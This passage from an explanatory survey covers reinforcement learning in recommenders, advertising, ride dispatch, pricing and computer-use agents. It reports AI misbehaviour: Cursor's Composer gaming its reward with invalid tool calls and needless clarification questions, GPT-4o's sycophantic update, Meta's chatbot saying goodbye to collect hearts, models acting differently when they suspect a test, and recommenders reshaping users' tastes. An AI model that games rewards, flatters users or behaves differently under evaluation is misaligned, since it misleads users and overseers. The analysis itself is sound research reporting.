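where $K$ is the number of draws that fill the page. With $K = 16$, a video whose probability is near zero gets a multiplier of about 16. At a probability of 0.3 it is almost certain to appear on the page already, and the multiplier is below 0.1. Training then stops pushing that video and leaves room for others.

The team ran A/B tests of these changes, randomly assigning users to the old or new version. The importance weight alone made no significant difference to viewing time, but it nearly tripled the share of candidates that the old policy had not favoured, and users watched 0.53% more videos. Adding the page correction then increased viewing time by 0.85%. These tests all compared two versions of the same reinforcement learning recommender, so they did not measure what reinforcement learning added over a conventional recommender.

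### Feeds, notifications and advertisements since 2025

Kuaishou tested another long-run method on 20% of its users in late 2024. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the method lengthened average watch time in the short-video feed by 0.131% and raised weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper equates a retention gain of this size with millions of additional active users, but it is unclear how, because 0.021% of a billion people is 210,000. The method had a far larger effect in an earlier live-stream test aimed at increasing revenue, which rose by 38.64%.

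LinkedIn's agent takes the most promising notification for a user and decides whether to send it as a push message, show it as a badge on the app's icon, or hold it back. The previous policy came from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that keeps value estimates low for actions the logs rarely contain. Ocejo and colleagues found such methods unstable and hard to reproduce at LinkedIn's scale, so they switched to a Decision Transformer. This model learns from logs to predict which action the old policy took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. In use, it receives a high target reward and outputs the kind of action that preceded such rewards in the logs. Physical Intelligence's robots similarly always receive the label "Advantage: positive".

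The training data came from 2% of users over one week, during which the old policy occasionally acted at random. In a live test, the new agent, which was trained by ordinary supervised prediction, brought 0.72% more visits than the old one. Both agents were optimized for long-run reward.

Meta's notification system, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, kept the value function. It sends a notification with a probability that depends on the difference between two estimates:

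$$\pi(\text{send} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[Q(s,\text{send}) - Q(s,\text{drop})]}}$$

A separate controller keeps the overall sending rate close to the previous system's, so the policy has to improve results by choosing better moments instead of interrupting people more often. The first version learned only from the previous system's logs and initially did no better than that system. It improved as daily retraining replaced those logs with data from its own decisions.

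Reinforcement learning is now also used to train language models that write ads. Meta offers advertisers a language model that suggests variations of their ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a new version, AdLlama. The researchers first trained a reward model on past ads that differed only in their wording, to predict which wording got more clicks. They then used PPO to train the language model to write text that scored well, with penalties for length and for straying too far from the original model.

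For ten weeks in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama, an ad-writing model trained with reinforcement learning on click data, or a model that had only imitated good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama got about 3.3 clicks per 100 views, compared with 3.1 for the others, an increase of 6.7%. The imitation model was never trained on click data, so the gain may be due as much to the data as to the learning method. The researchers would have preferred to reward purchases, but they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. No text ran until an advertiser selected it.

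### Bidding with other people's money

An advertiser usually gives a platform a budget and an end date, and software bids in an auction each time a user is about to see an ad. At Pinterest, a conventional feedback controller sets the bids, raising them when spending falls behind schedule and lowering them when it runs ahead. A single group of controller settings can't suit hundreds of thousands of different campaigns, but a neural network that set the bids itself could waste budgets before anyone found out why.

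Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest*, limited the agent to setting two of the bidding controller's parameters once a day for each campaign. The agent can lower each parameter by one step, leave it unchanged or raise it by one step. The nine possible actions all stay close to a configuration that Pinterest already trusted. The controller still adjusts the bids every few seconds.

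The agent estimates two quantities for each action, the effect on budget use and the effect on cost per click, and combines them:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = Q^{\text{budget}}(s,a) - w(d)\,Q^{\text{cost}}(s,a)$$

The weight $w(d)$ shrinks as the number of remaining days $d$ falls. Early in a campaign, unspent money rolls over to the next day, so the agent can wait for cheap clicks. Near the end, spending the budget matters more. The engineers wrote this trade-off between today and later days into $w(d)$ by hand. The agent does not learn it, because its discount factor is zero, which makes it a contextual bandit.

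Pinterest explores by setting aside part of each campaign's budget and applying randomly chosen settings to it, so exploration costs money. Unlike YouTube, it therefore knows the exact probabilities behind its logged actions.

In a seven-day test, cost per click fell by 0.25% and revenue stayed about the same. For two months after the launch, Zhou and colleagues compared traffic handled by the agent with a small share that still used the default settings. Cost per click was 0.7% to 1% lower with the agent, but the comparison group was too small for a statistical test.

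### Sending drivers across a city

Always sending the nearest free driver can leave too few drivers in the areas where the next requests will come from. Lyft therefore considers all open requests and free drivers together every few seconds and looks for the set of matches with the highest total score. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) describe how Lyft began using reinforcement learning to set these scores.

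The value function $V(s)$ estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. The score of a trip is the fare plus the change in the driver's prospects:

$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\,(\gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s))$$

Here $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ the chance of a cancellation, $d$ the length of the trip and $s'$ its destination. If we ignore discounting and cancellations, then for a driver whose current value is \$190, a \$20 trip to a quiet suburb with a value of \$180 scores 10. A \$15 trip to a busy district with a value of \$200 scores 25, so the trip with the lower fare is the better match.

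Lyft's software learns while it is in use, correcting the values after every round of matching with the same temporal-difference rule that the warehouse robot used for its aisles. When drivers became scarce in Miami on New Year's Eve, the values there rose, then fell back within the week. The team stored the values in a form that engineers could inspect because they considered a deep network too opaque for such a critical system. In the mathematical model, each driver is an agent, but Lyft's software chooses the action.

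Lyft compared the two algorithms with a switchback test, which switched each entire region back and forth between them. An ordinary A/B test would not have worked because riders in both groups would have shared the same drivers, so any improvement in where drivers ended up would have helped the comparison group too. After each switch to the new algorithm, most measurements took two to three hours to settle, so each period had to last more than four hours.

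With Lyft's new algorithm, 13% fewer requests went without a driver, and riders cancelled 3% less often. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than \$30 million a year, and introduced the algorithm everywhere in 2021.

The ride-hailing company DiDi tested a similar live-learning dispatcher for two weeks in five cities. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that drivers' total income rose by 1.34% on average, weighted by the number of calls. The effect ranged from a gain of 1.98% in one large city to a loss of 0.74% in a small one. The team suspects that where drivers and riders are sparse, a method that considers only immediate rewards already does about as well as possible. DiDi switched algorithms every three hours. If its cities take as long as Lyft's to settle after a switch, much of the data was collected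 before they had settled, and the test may have understated the effect.

DiDi made the dispatcher its main one in a major international market in December 2021, but it may not have kept that role. *GenMatch* (2026) says the system deployed in DiDi's international markets predicts the outcome of each possible match and combines the predictions with a formula that engineers wrote by hand.

### Can pricing agents learn to keep prices high?

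Bidding and dispatch agents work for one platform, but pricing agents may work for competitors, and economists worry that they could learn to stop competing. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) defines algorithmic collusion as independent pricing algorithms arriving at prices above the competitive level. The algorithms don't have to communicate, and nobody has to intend the result.

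Imagine two petrol stations that each choose a high or a low price every day. If both choose high, each earns 10. If both choose low, each earns 6. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 and its rival earns 2. On any single day, the low price pays better whatever the rival does. But suppose that undercutting once leads to low prices forever after. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying high is worth

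$$\frac{10}{1-0.9} = 100$$

and undercutting is worth

$$14 + \frac{0.9 \times 6}{1-0.9} = 68$$

So the threat of a price war can keep prices high, provided that each station expects the other to carry it out.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can discover such threats by themselves. They had Q-learning programs, which learn the value of each price in each situation by trial and error, set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back. Later simulations, reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), produced high prices when sellers took turns and when they could observe each other only imperfectly.

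One objection is that high prices may come from poor learning, with no threat behind them. Contextual bandits and simpler bandit algorithms don't look ahead, so the prospect of a price war can't deter them, yet some also reach high prices. Suppose both stations' programs happen to try the high and low prices on the same days. Each records 10 for the high price and 6 for the low price, but never the 14 it could earn by undercutting, so it rates the high price as better. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites earlier work on this kind of coincidence and shows that software can also set prices too high without threats or reinforcement learning, by fitting a faulty model of demand and then picking the best price under that model.

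The forced price cut is the best reply to this objection, because there would be no reason to expect retaliation from programs that had merely failed to learn. It shows that threats can emerge in that simulated market, but not that they explain high prices elsewhere. Customers pay the same whether the cause is threats or failed learning, but the cause matters for the remedy, since better learning would correct the failure but might strengthen the threats.

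High prices are not inevitable either. Some algorithms also calculate what they would have earned at the prices they did not charge, so in the example they would detect the missing 14. A 2024 study cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* found that this feature can determine whether prices end up competitive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) covers families of algorithms that provably reach the outcome of ordinary one-day competition.

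The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had merely been better at predicting demand, a lone adopter should have gained too. The economists had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Nobody has shown that the stations' algorithms use reinforcement learning, so the study is evidence about pricing software in general.

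Brown and MacKay found in 2023 that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, prices rise for all of them, even if no seller uses a learning algorithm. This finding is somewhat at odds with the German result, where one station's adoption was not enough to raise prices.

Most of this research covers markets with two sellers. Theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as more firms compete, so the results may not carry over to a website with dozens of sellers. If programs learn to keep prices high, current law may do little to stop them. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that current legal theory focuses on explicit agreements, and two programs that never communicate don't make one.

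## How are language models trained to use computers and websites?

Computer-use agents carry out their own decisions, unlike Meta's ad-writing model, which only proposed text that an advertiser could choose to run. For example, a user might ask an agent to export the overdue invoices in a spreadsheet as a PDF.

### What the agent observes and does

The simplest design gives the model the same view as a person. Qwen-CUA, which Alibaba's Qwen team describes in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), receives only screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions, so it can operate almost any program made for people. But it is slow, taking an average of 219 turns per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long office workflows. Screenshots also fill up the model's limited input, so the software keeps at most 20. When there are more, it replaces the ten oldest with a text placeholder but keeps the record of the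 model's reasoning and actions.

Web agents often also receive the page's underlying structure as text, which lets them pick a button by reference instead of by its position on the screen. Coding agents may not need a screen. Composer 2, the subject of Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), reads and edits files, runs shell commands, and searches the code and the web. Its observations are the text these tools return.

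Running code is often quicker than clicking, but a model has to learn when to use each. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a code tool to a model that had worked by clicking, and its success rate fell from about 34% to 32%. When the Qwen team gave Qwen-CUA a command line, it took an average of 49 turns per task instead of 64, but its score dropped from 58.7 to 55.1.

### From a pretrained model to an agent

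Developers start from a pretrained model that can already read, write code and recognize what is in an image. They then usually train it in four steps and repeat the last three many times:

1. The model imitates recorded sessions by learning to predict each action from what came before it. The recordings come from people or from a stronger model. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the teacher and kept only sessions that passed a check.
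2. The model attempts tasks in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.
3. A program checks the outcome, for example by opening the exported PDF, and turns the result into a reward.
4. A training algorithm makes the actions in the better attempts more probable.

The second step requires a lot of computing infrastructure. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe a platform on which one unit of about 160 machines runs some 3 million sandboxes a day. One machine can hold up to 3,200 lighter sandboxes, because each sits idle while the model generates its next action. The platform treats every agent as untrusted, since an agent may corrupt files, use up resources or hack its reward.

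### Comparing attempts at the same task

PPO normally relies on a critic, but group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. The model attempts the same task several times from the same starting state, and each attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. If seven of the eight had succeeded, each success would get only about +0.38, because success at an easy task gives little information about which actions helped.

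The model writes its reasoning and its actions, including mouse clicks, as tokens (words or pieces of words). In simplified form, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i \, \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{u=1}^{n_i} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,u} \mid h_{i,u})$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts, $n_i$ the number of tokens in attempt $i$, $y_{i,u}$ one of those tokens and $h_{i,u}$ everything the model had in front of it when it wrote that token. Tokens in successful attempts become more probable and tokens in failed ones less probable. If the policy has changed since the attempt, the algorithm adds an importance weight like the one YouTube used for old logs, and limits its effect.

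Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced along with the useful steps. This partly averages out over many groups, because detours also occur in failed attempts. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The Qwen team therefore ran eight trials of each candidate task and kept only the tasks with at least one success and one failure.

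Developers disagree about both divisions in these formulas. Cursor dropped the division by $\sigma_r$ because its reward includes more than correctness. Suppose all eight attempts at a programming task are correct, but four earn 1.00 and the other four earn 0.99 because they are slightly wordy. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had succeeded and four had failed. Without the division, they would be +0.005 and −0.005.

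Cursor also dropped the division by length, $n_i$, because it biases training by penalizing long failures less per token. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens does. Length caused a different problem for Yang and colleagues, whose agent used more and more code in early runs while its performance fell. They attributed this to long scripts outweighing short clicks in the update, so they changed the importance weight to count each action equally, whatever its length.

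Composer 2's reward covers correctness, brevity and coding style, with penalties for faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor added some terms after watching what the model did in training. At one point it started putting long chains of reasoning into code comments, and at another it used only the terminal. The penalty for effort $x$, which combines tokens, tool calls and turns, is

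$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first 3 units of effort add 2 to the penalty, the next 5 add another 2, and the next 7 add another 2. The same wasted effort therefore adds more to the penalty on a quick fix than on a job that needs hundreds of tool calls.

### NorthCUA, from tasks to results

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for desktop and web use. A Shanghai company built and released three versions, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 9, 35 and 397 billion parameters.

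Each task consists of a request, a starting state with the necessary files, and a way of checking the result. Many tasks started from help forums and tutorials, which describe useful work but rarely include the files, so a separate agent found or generated the missing files. For example, if someone had asked how to compare orders with shipments and only an order table was available, the agent created a shipment table with matching order numbers.

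Zhang and colleagues also tested the checking programs on prepared outcomes. For example, if a task requires approving some records and exporting a summary, the checker should pass a result that does both and fail one that approves the right records but leaves out the export. Any checker that gave a wrong verdict was sent back for repair.

Training had three stages. The first used more than 100,000 recorded sessions, totaling over 4 million steps, and about 40,000 examples of finding a control on a screenshot. For the second, the team selected about 3,000 long sessions that had passed a programmed check and averaged roughly 100 steps each.

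When a task was so hard that ordinary attempts never produced a session worth copying, the team saved the computer's state whenever an attempt reached a milestone and let further attempts continue from there. It also turned lessons from failed attempts into written instructions. One agent building a sales dashboard failed its first attempt because the chart colours were wrong, but a new attempt with revised instructions passed all 26 checks.

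The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on about 1,500 desktop and 500 web tasks whose outcomes had varied in trials. In one desktop task, from a separate training run, the agent had to switch the Thunderbird mail program to its Tags view, hide the "Get Messages" button and close the program. Two attempts began with the same five actions, but the first then hid the entire header containing the button, while the second hid only the button. The button disappeared from the screen both times, but the checker read the saved settings and gave the first attempt 0 and the second 1. Five of the eight attempts in that group succeeded, so by the formula above, each success would get an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29.

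The table gives scores in per cent for the smallest and largest models after each stage. OSWorld-Verified has 361 tasks in ordinary desktop applications, OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks, and WebArena-Verified has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites.

| Model and stage | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully complete | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, broad demonstrations | 68.7 | 0.9 | 24.2 | 54.9 |
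| 9B, long demonstrations | 76.1 | 12.0 | 40.9 | 64.2 |
| 9B, reinforcement learning | 78.9 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 67.2 |
| 397B, broad demonstrations | 75.8 | 9.3 | 30.6 | 69.1 |
| 397B, long demonstrations | 85.9 | 27.3 | 63.6 | 69.6 |
| 397B, reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 30.6 | 66.8 | 73.9 |

### How much reinforcement learning added

The original Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scores 62.2% on OSWorld-Verified, though the test conditions may have differed. If the figures are comparable, pretraining and Alibaba's own later training supplied most of the final 88.6%, NorthCUA's demonstrations added about 24 points, and reinforcement learning added just under 3. On the web tasks, reinforcement learning raised this model's score by 4.3 points, more than the half a point added by the long demonstrations.

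For any one model, a gain of 2 to 3 points on 361 tasks could be chance, since it amounts to only seven to ten tasks. But all three model sizes improved on both the desktop and the web benchmark, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Reinforcement learning was the last stage of training, after earlier stages had made the easier gains, and it reduced the largest model's remaining desktop failures by about a fifth.

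Yang and colleagues ran a more informative test, training a 27-billion-parameter model with and without demonstrations. The model started at about 46% on OSWorld-Verified. Demonstrations raised its score to about 63%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to 66.4%. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations added only 1.7 points to the starting score. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar result for a 35-billion-parameter model, where skipping demonstrations hurt performance more than any other change to the reinforcement learning recipe. This may be because the group-relative formula gives no training signal when all eight attempts in a group fail, as usually happens when a model almost never succeeds.

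Qwen-CUA's gain from reinforcement learning was also modest. Its score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770, then slipped to 0.762 by the end of the run. The Qwen team kept the peak version, so 0.770 probably slightly overstates its performance.

To study how the stages interact, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller model with different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code after pretraining, the more reward it later received, so part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning depends on what the model had already learned.

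Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model pick solutions it could already produce. If so, training should raise its average score but not its best-of-$K$ score, which counts only the best of $K$ tries. Both scores rose for Composer 2, which Cursor takes as a sign that the model can reach more correct solutions than before. I think this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best-of-$K$ score can also rise when a model gets better at tasks it could already solve occasionally. For example, if training raises the chance of solving a task from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in eight tries rises from 8% to 57%.

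These ablations all used models built on openly released weights, so they don't show how much each component contributes to the gains in the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Why agents practise on copies

An agent that learns by trial and error on a live shopping site might place orders, post messages or break the site's rules. Many sites also block automated visitors. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one benchmark that uses live websites, and that changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks in another out of date.

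Group-relative training also needs every attempt at a task to start from the same state. If the first of eight attempts buys the last seat on a flight, the other seven face a different task. Developers can reset a copy of a website and check its database to see exactly what the agent changed.

Language models now build many of these copies. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent recreate 149 sites from screenshots, which took an average of 84 minutes and cost an average of \$3.60 per site. In a small human check, about 90% of the functions tested worked, but the automatic checkers judged task completion correctly only 76% of the time. Most of the errors came from resets that filled the database with different random data. Running the checker again could catch these errors, which would otherwise sometimes reward an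 agent in training for tasks it had failed.

WebHarbor used people to find such defects. In a pilot of 26 automatically built sites, 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. Volunteers then spent about five months reviewing site copies and having coding agents repair them, which produced 153 sites with 3,518 tasks. Almost a third of the tasks require the agent to log in.

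Practice on copies of websites carries over to real ones. Chae and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate its own successful attempts on copies, much as the robot fleet did. Its success rate on 220 tasks on live sites rose from 13.2% to 20.5%. They argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots, as long as the copy reproduces the site's functions. That seems right for menus and forms, which are software in both places, but less convincing for what happens after the agent sends a message.

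### What the copies leave out

Simplified copies of real websites leave out pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, so the benchmark in *WebForge* (2026) adds them to its generated sites. Copies also usually stay the same while real sites are redesigned, so *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on several versions of the same site.

Agents pick up habits from the environment they train in. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares an agent trained on simulated web searches with one trained on a live search engine. At the start of training, both opened about 2.5 full pages per task. The simulated results deliberately left out detail, and the agent trained on them ended up opening 4.0 pages. Live results often already contained the answer, and the other agent dropped to 1.5. The agent that read more scored slightly higher, but an accidental quirk in a simulation could teach an unwanted habit.

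Copied websites also mostly lack other people, such as sellers who might get annoyed on a marketplace or readers on a forum. The Qwen team trained its agent with a simulated user who answers questions when a request is unclear, but this user represents the person giving the instructions, not the people those instructions affect.

Real payments are another gap. Chae and colleagues check their tasks through an interface that excludes payments, authentication and personal data. WebHarbor's copies include bookings and purchases, but no money moves, and resetting a copy cancels every order.

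The resets also hide the difference between harmless and harmful failures. If the task is to cancel one of two hotel bookings, giving up and canceling the wrong booking both earn 0. Both attempts therefore get the same advantage, and training doesn't teach the model to favor giving up. A designer could subtract more for the wrong cancellation, but only for damage that someone thought to check. The Qwen team let its agent operate real websites through an internal browser extension, but had it ask the user for confirmation before consequential steps, such as those in buying a cloud server.

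### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently in a copy because it recognizes that it is in one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that making a test environment more realistic can't remove every clue. If the task is a high-stakes job that nobody yet gives to AI systems, the job itself suggests to the model that it is being tested.

*SayDo* (2026) reports on language models controlling simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its visible reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was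 probably in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, but poured the liquid anyway.

Experiments that change a model's suspicion that it is being tested provide stronger evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who manipulated models' awareness of being tested and found that safety-relevant behaviour shifted. The size and direction varied between models, so a test could make a model look either safer or less safe than it would be in use. Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test also misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down.

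### How capable the agents are in late 2026

Zhang and colleagues' November 2026 report compiles recent scores as percentages. The developers did not all test under the same conditions, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully complete | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Pro (397B) | 88.6 | 30.6 | 66.8 | 73.9 |
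| Qwen-CUA-Max | 87.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | 36.1 | 72.9 | 71.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 41.7 | 77.9 | – |
| Kimi-K3 | 84.8 | – | 58.3 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2 | 27.3 | 62.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 71.6 |

Agents now complete most short desktop tasks, but the best agent in the table fully completes about two in five of the long ones. It still earns 78% of the partial credit on those, so it usually completes most of a task but gets something wrong. Small error rates add up over long tasks, and an agent that made an unrecoverable mistake in 1% of its steps would finish a 200-step task only 13% of the time. Agents also have trouble carrying information between websites. NorthCUA's largest model completed 76% of the WebArena-Verified tasks that involve a single site, but only 35% (17 of 48) of those that involve several.

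Solutions to public coding benchmarks have leaked into training data, which makes scores on those benchmarks harder to trust. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of bug-fixing tasks, after finding that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. Cursor's own benchmark uses tasks from its engineers' work, with short, vague requests and a median of 181 changed lines. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on it in March 2026.

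The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring economic value. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

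## What happens when an agent learns from the people who use it?

A program can check whether a computer-use agent exported the right PDF, but it can't easily check whether a chatbot gave good advice or whether a team will want to keep the code that an agent wrote. For goals like these, many developers use the reactions of users, such as clicks, ratings, complaints and edits that people keep or undo. These reactions are proxy rewards, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designers want. They take little effort to collect, and they come from the real environment instead of a simulator. But users may give bad advice a good rating, and an agent can sometimes raise its reward by changing its users' tastes instead of serving the ones they already have.

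### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, first learned in simulated programming environments. In March 2026 Cursor described a further stage of training, in which Composer learns from customers' work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer on which an agent runs commands is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent.

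In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps nearly all the data on-policy, so training rarely has to correct for data from an older version. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of them.

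In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error with these figures. Edit survival is probably a better reward than a rating, because users have to work with the code they keep. However, people also keep bad code that they haven't read closely.

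Composer also learned two ways to hack its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Because training penalized failed attempts but not invalid calls, the invalid calls probably became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

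In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being good is then worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, so asking a question earns more. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in Cursor's reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The team noticed the falling share of edits through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

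Jackson and colleagues argue that live learning makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This argument is good for faults that annoy people immediately, such as broken tool calls, but much weaker for faults that people enjoy.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

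On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025)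 reports a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from them.

Composer's developers could correct it within hours, in small steps. OpenAI instead trained GPT-4o on collected feedback and then released it as a fixed model, so its behaviour changed all at once.

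Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users in an A/B test liked the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. OpenAI went ahead because of those results, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It had no release check for sycophancy, and the A/B test was a poor safeguard against it because it measured user approval, which training had just rewarded the model for getting.

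Complaints began at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned trials with volunteers before some releases. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

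The rollback didn't remove all the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Such cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. The April update also can't have caused all of them, since OpenAI had already received troubling reports in March.

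### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled test at Meta of how a language model changes as its training gives more weight to user reactions. The reaction was a heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

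The team then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the high one (from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies). The team treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the 9.7% rise is less certain than it appears, while the 28% rise is much more certain.

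Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the high one. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also learned to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one as they sign off. With the high weight, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished.

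Hearts had seemed a sensible reward because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. But this correlation was found under the old model and may not hold after training. For example, a chatbot that says goodbye too early can receive more hearts while giving people less reason to stay.

### When changing the user pays

An agent can raise its ratings immediately by flattering its users. An agent that optimizes over a longer period may also gain by changing what its users will want later.

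Take a recommender that serves one person for ten sessions. If it shows varied items, it earns an average of 0.5 clicks per session, for a total of

$$10 \times 0.5 = 5.0$$

Alternatively, it can start with two sessions of provocative items. These earn only 0.3 clicks each, but they shift the person's taste, so that the next eight sessions of similar items earn 0.8 each:

$$2 \times 0.3 + 8 \times 0.8 = 7.0$$

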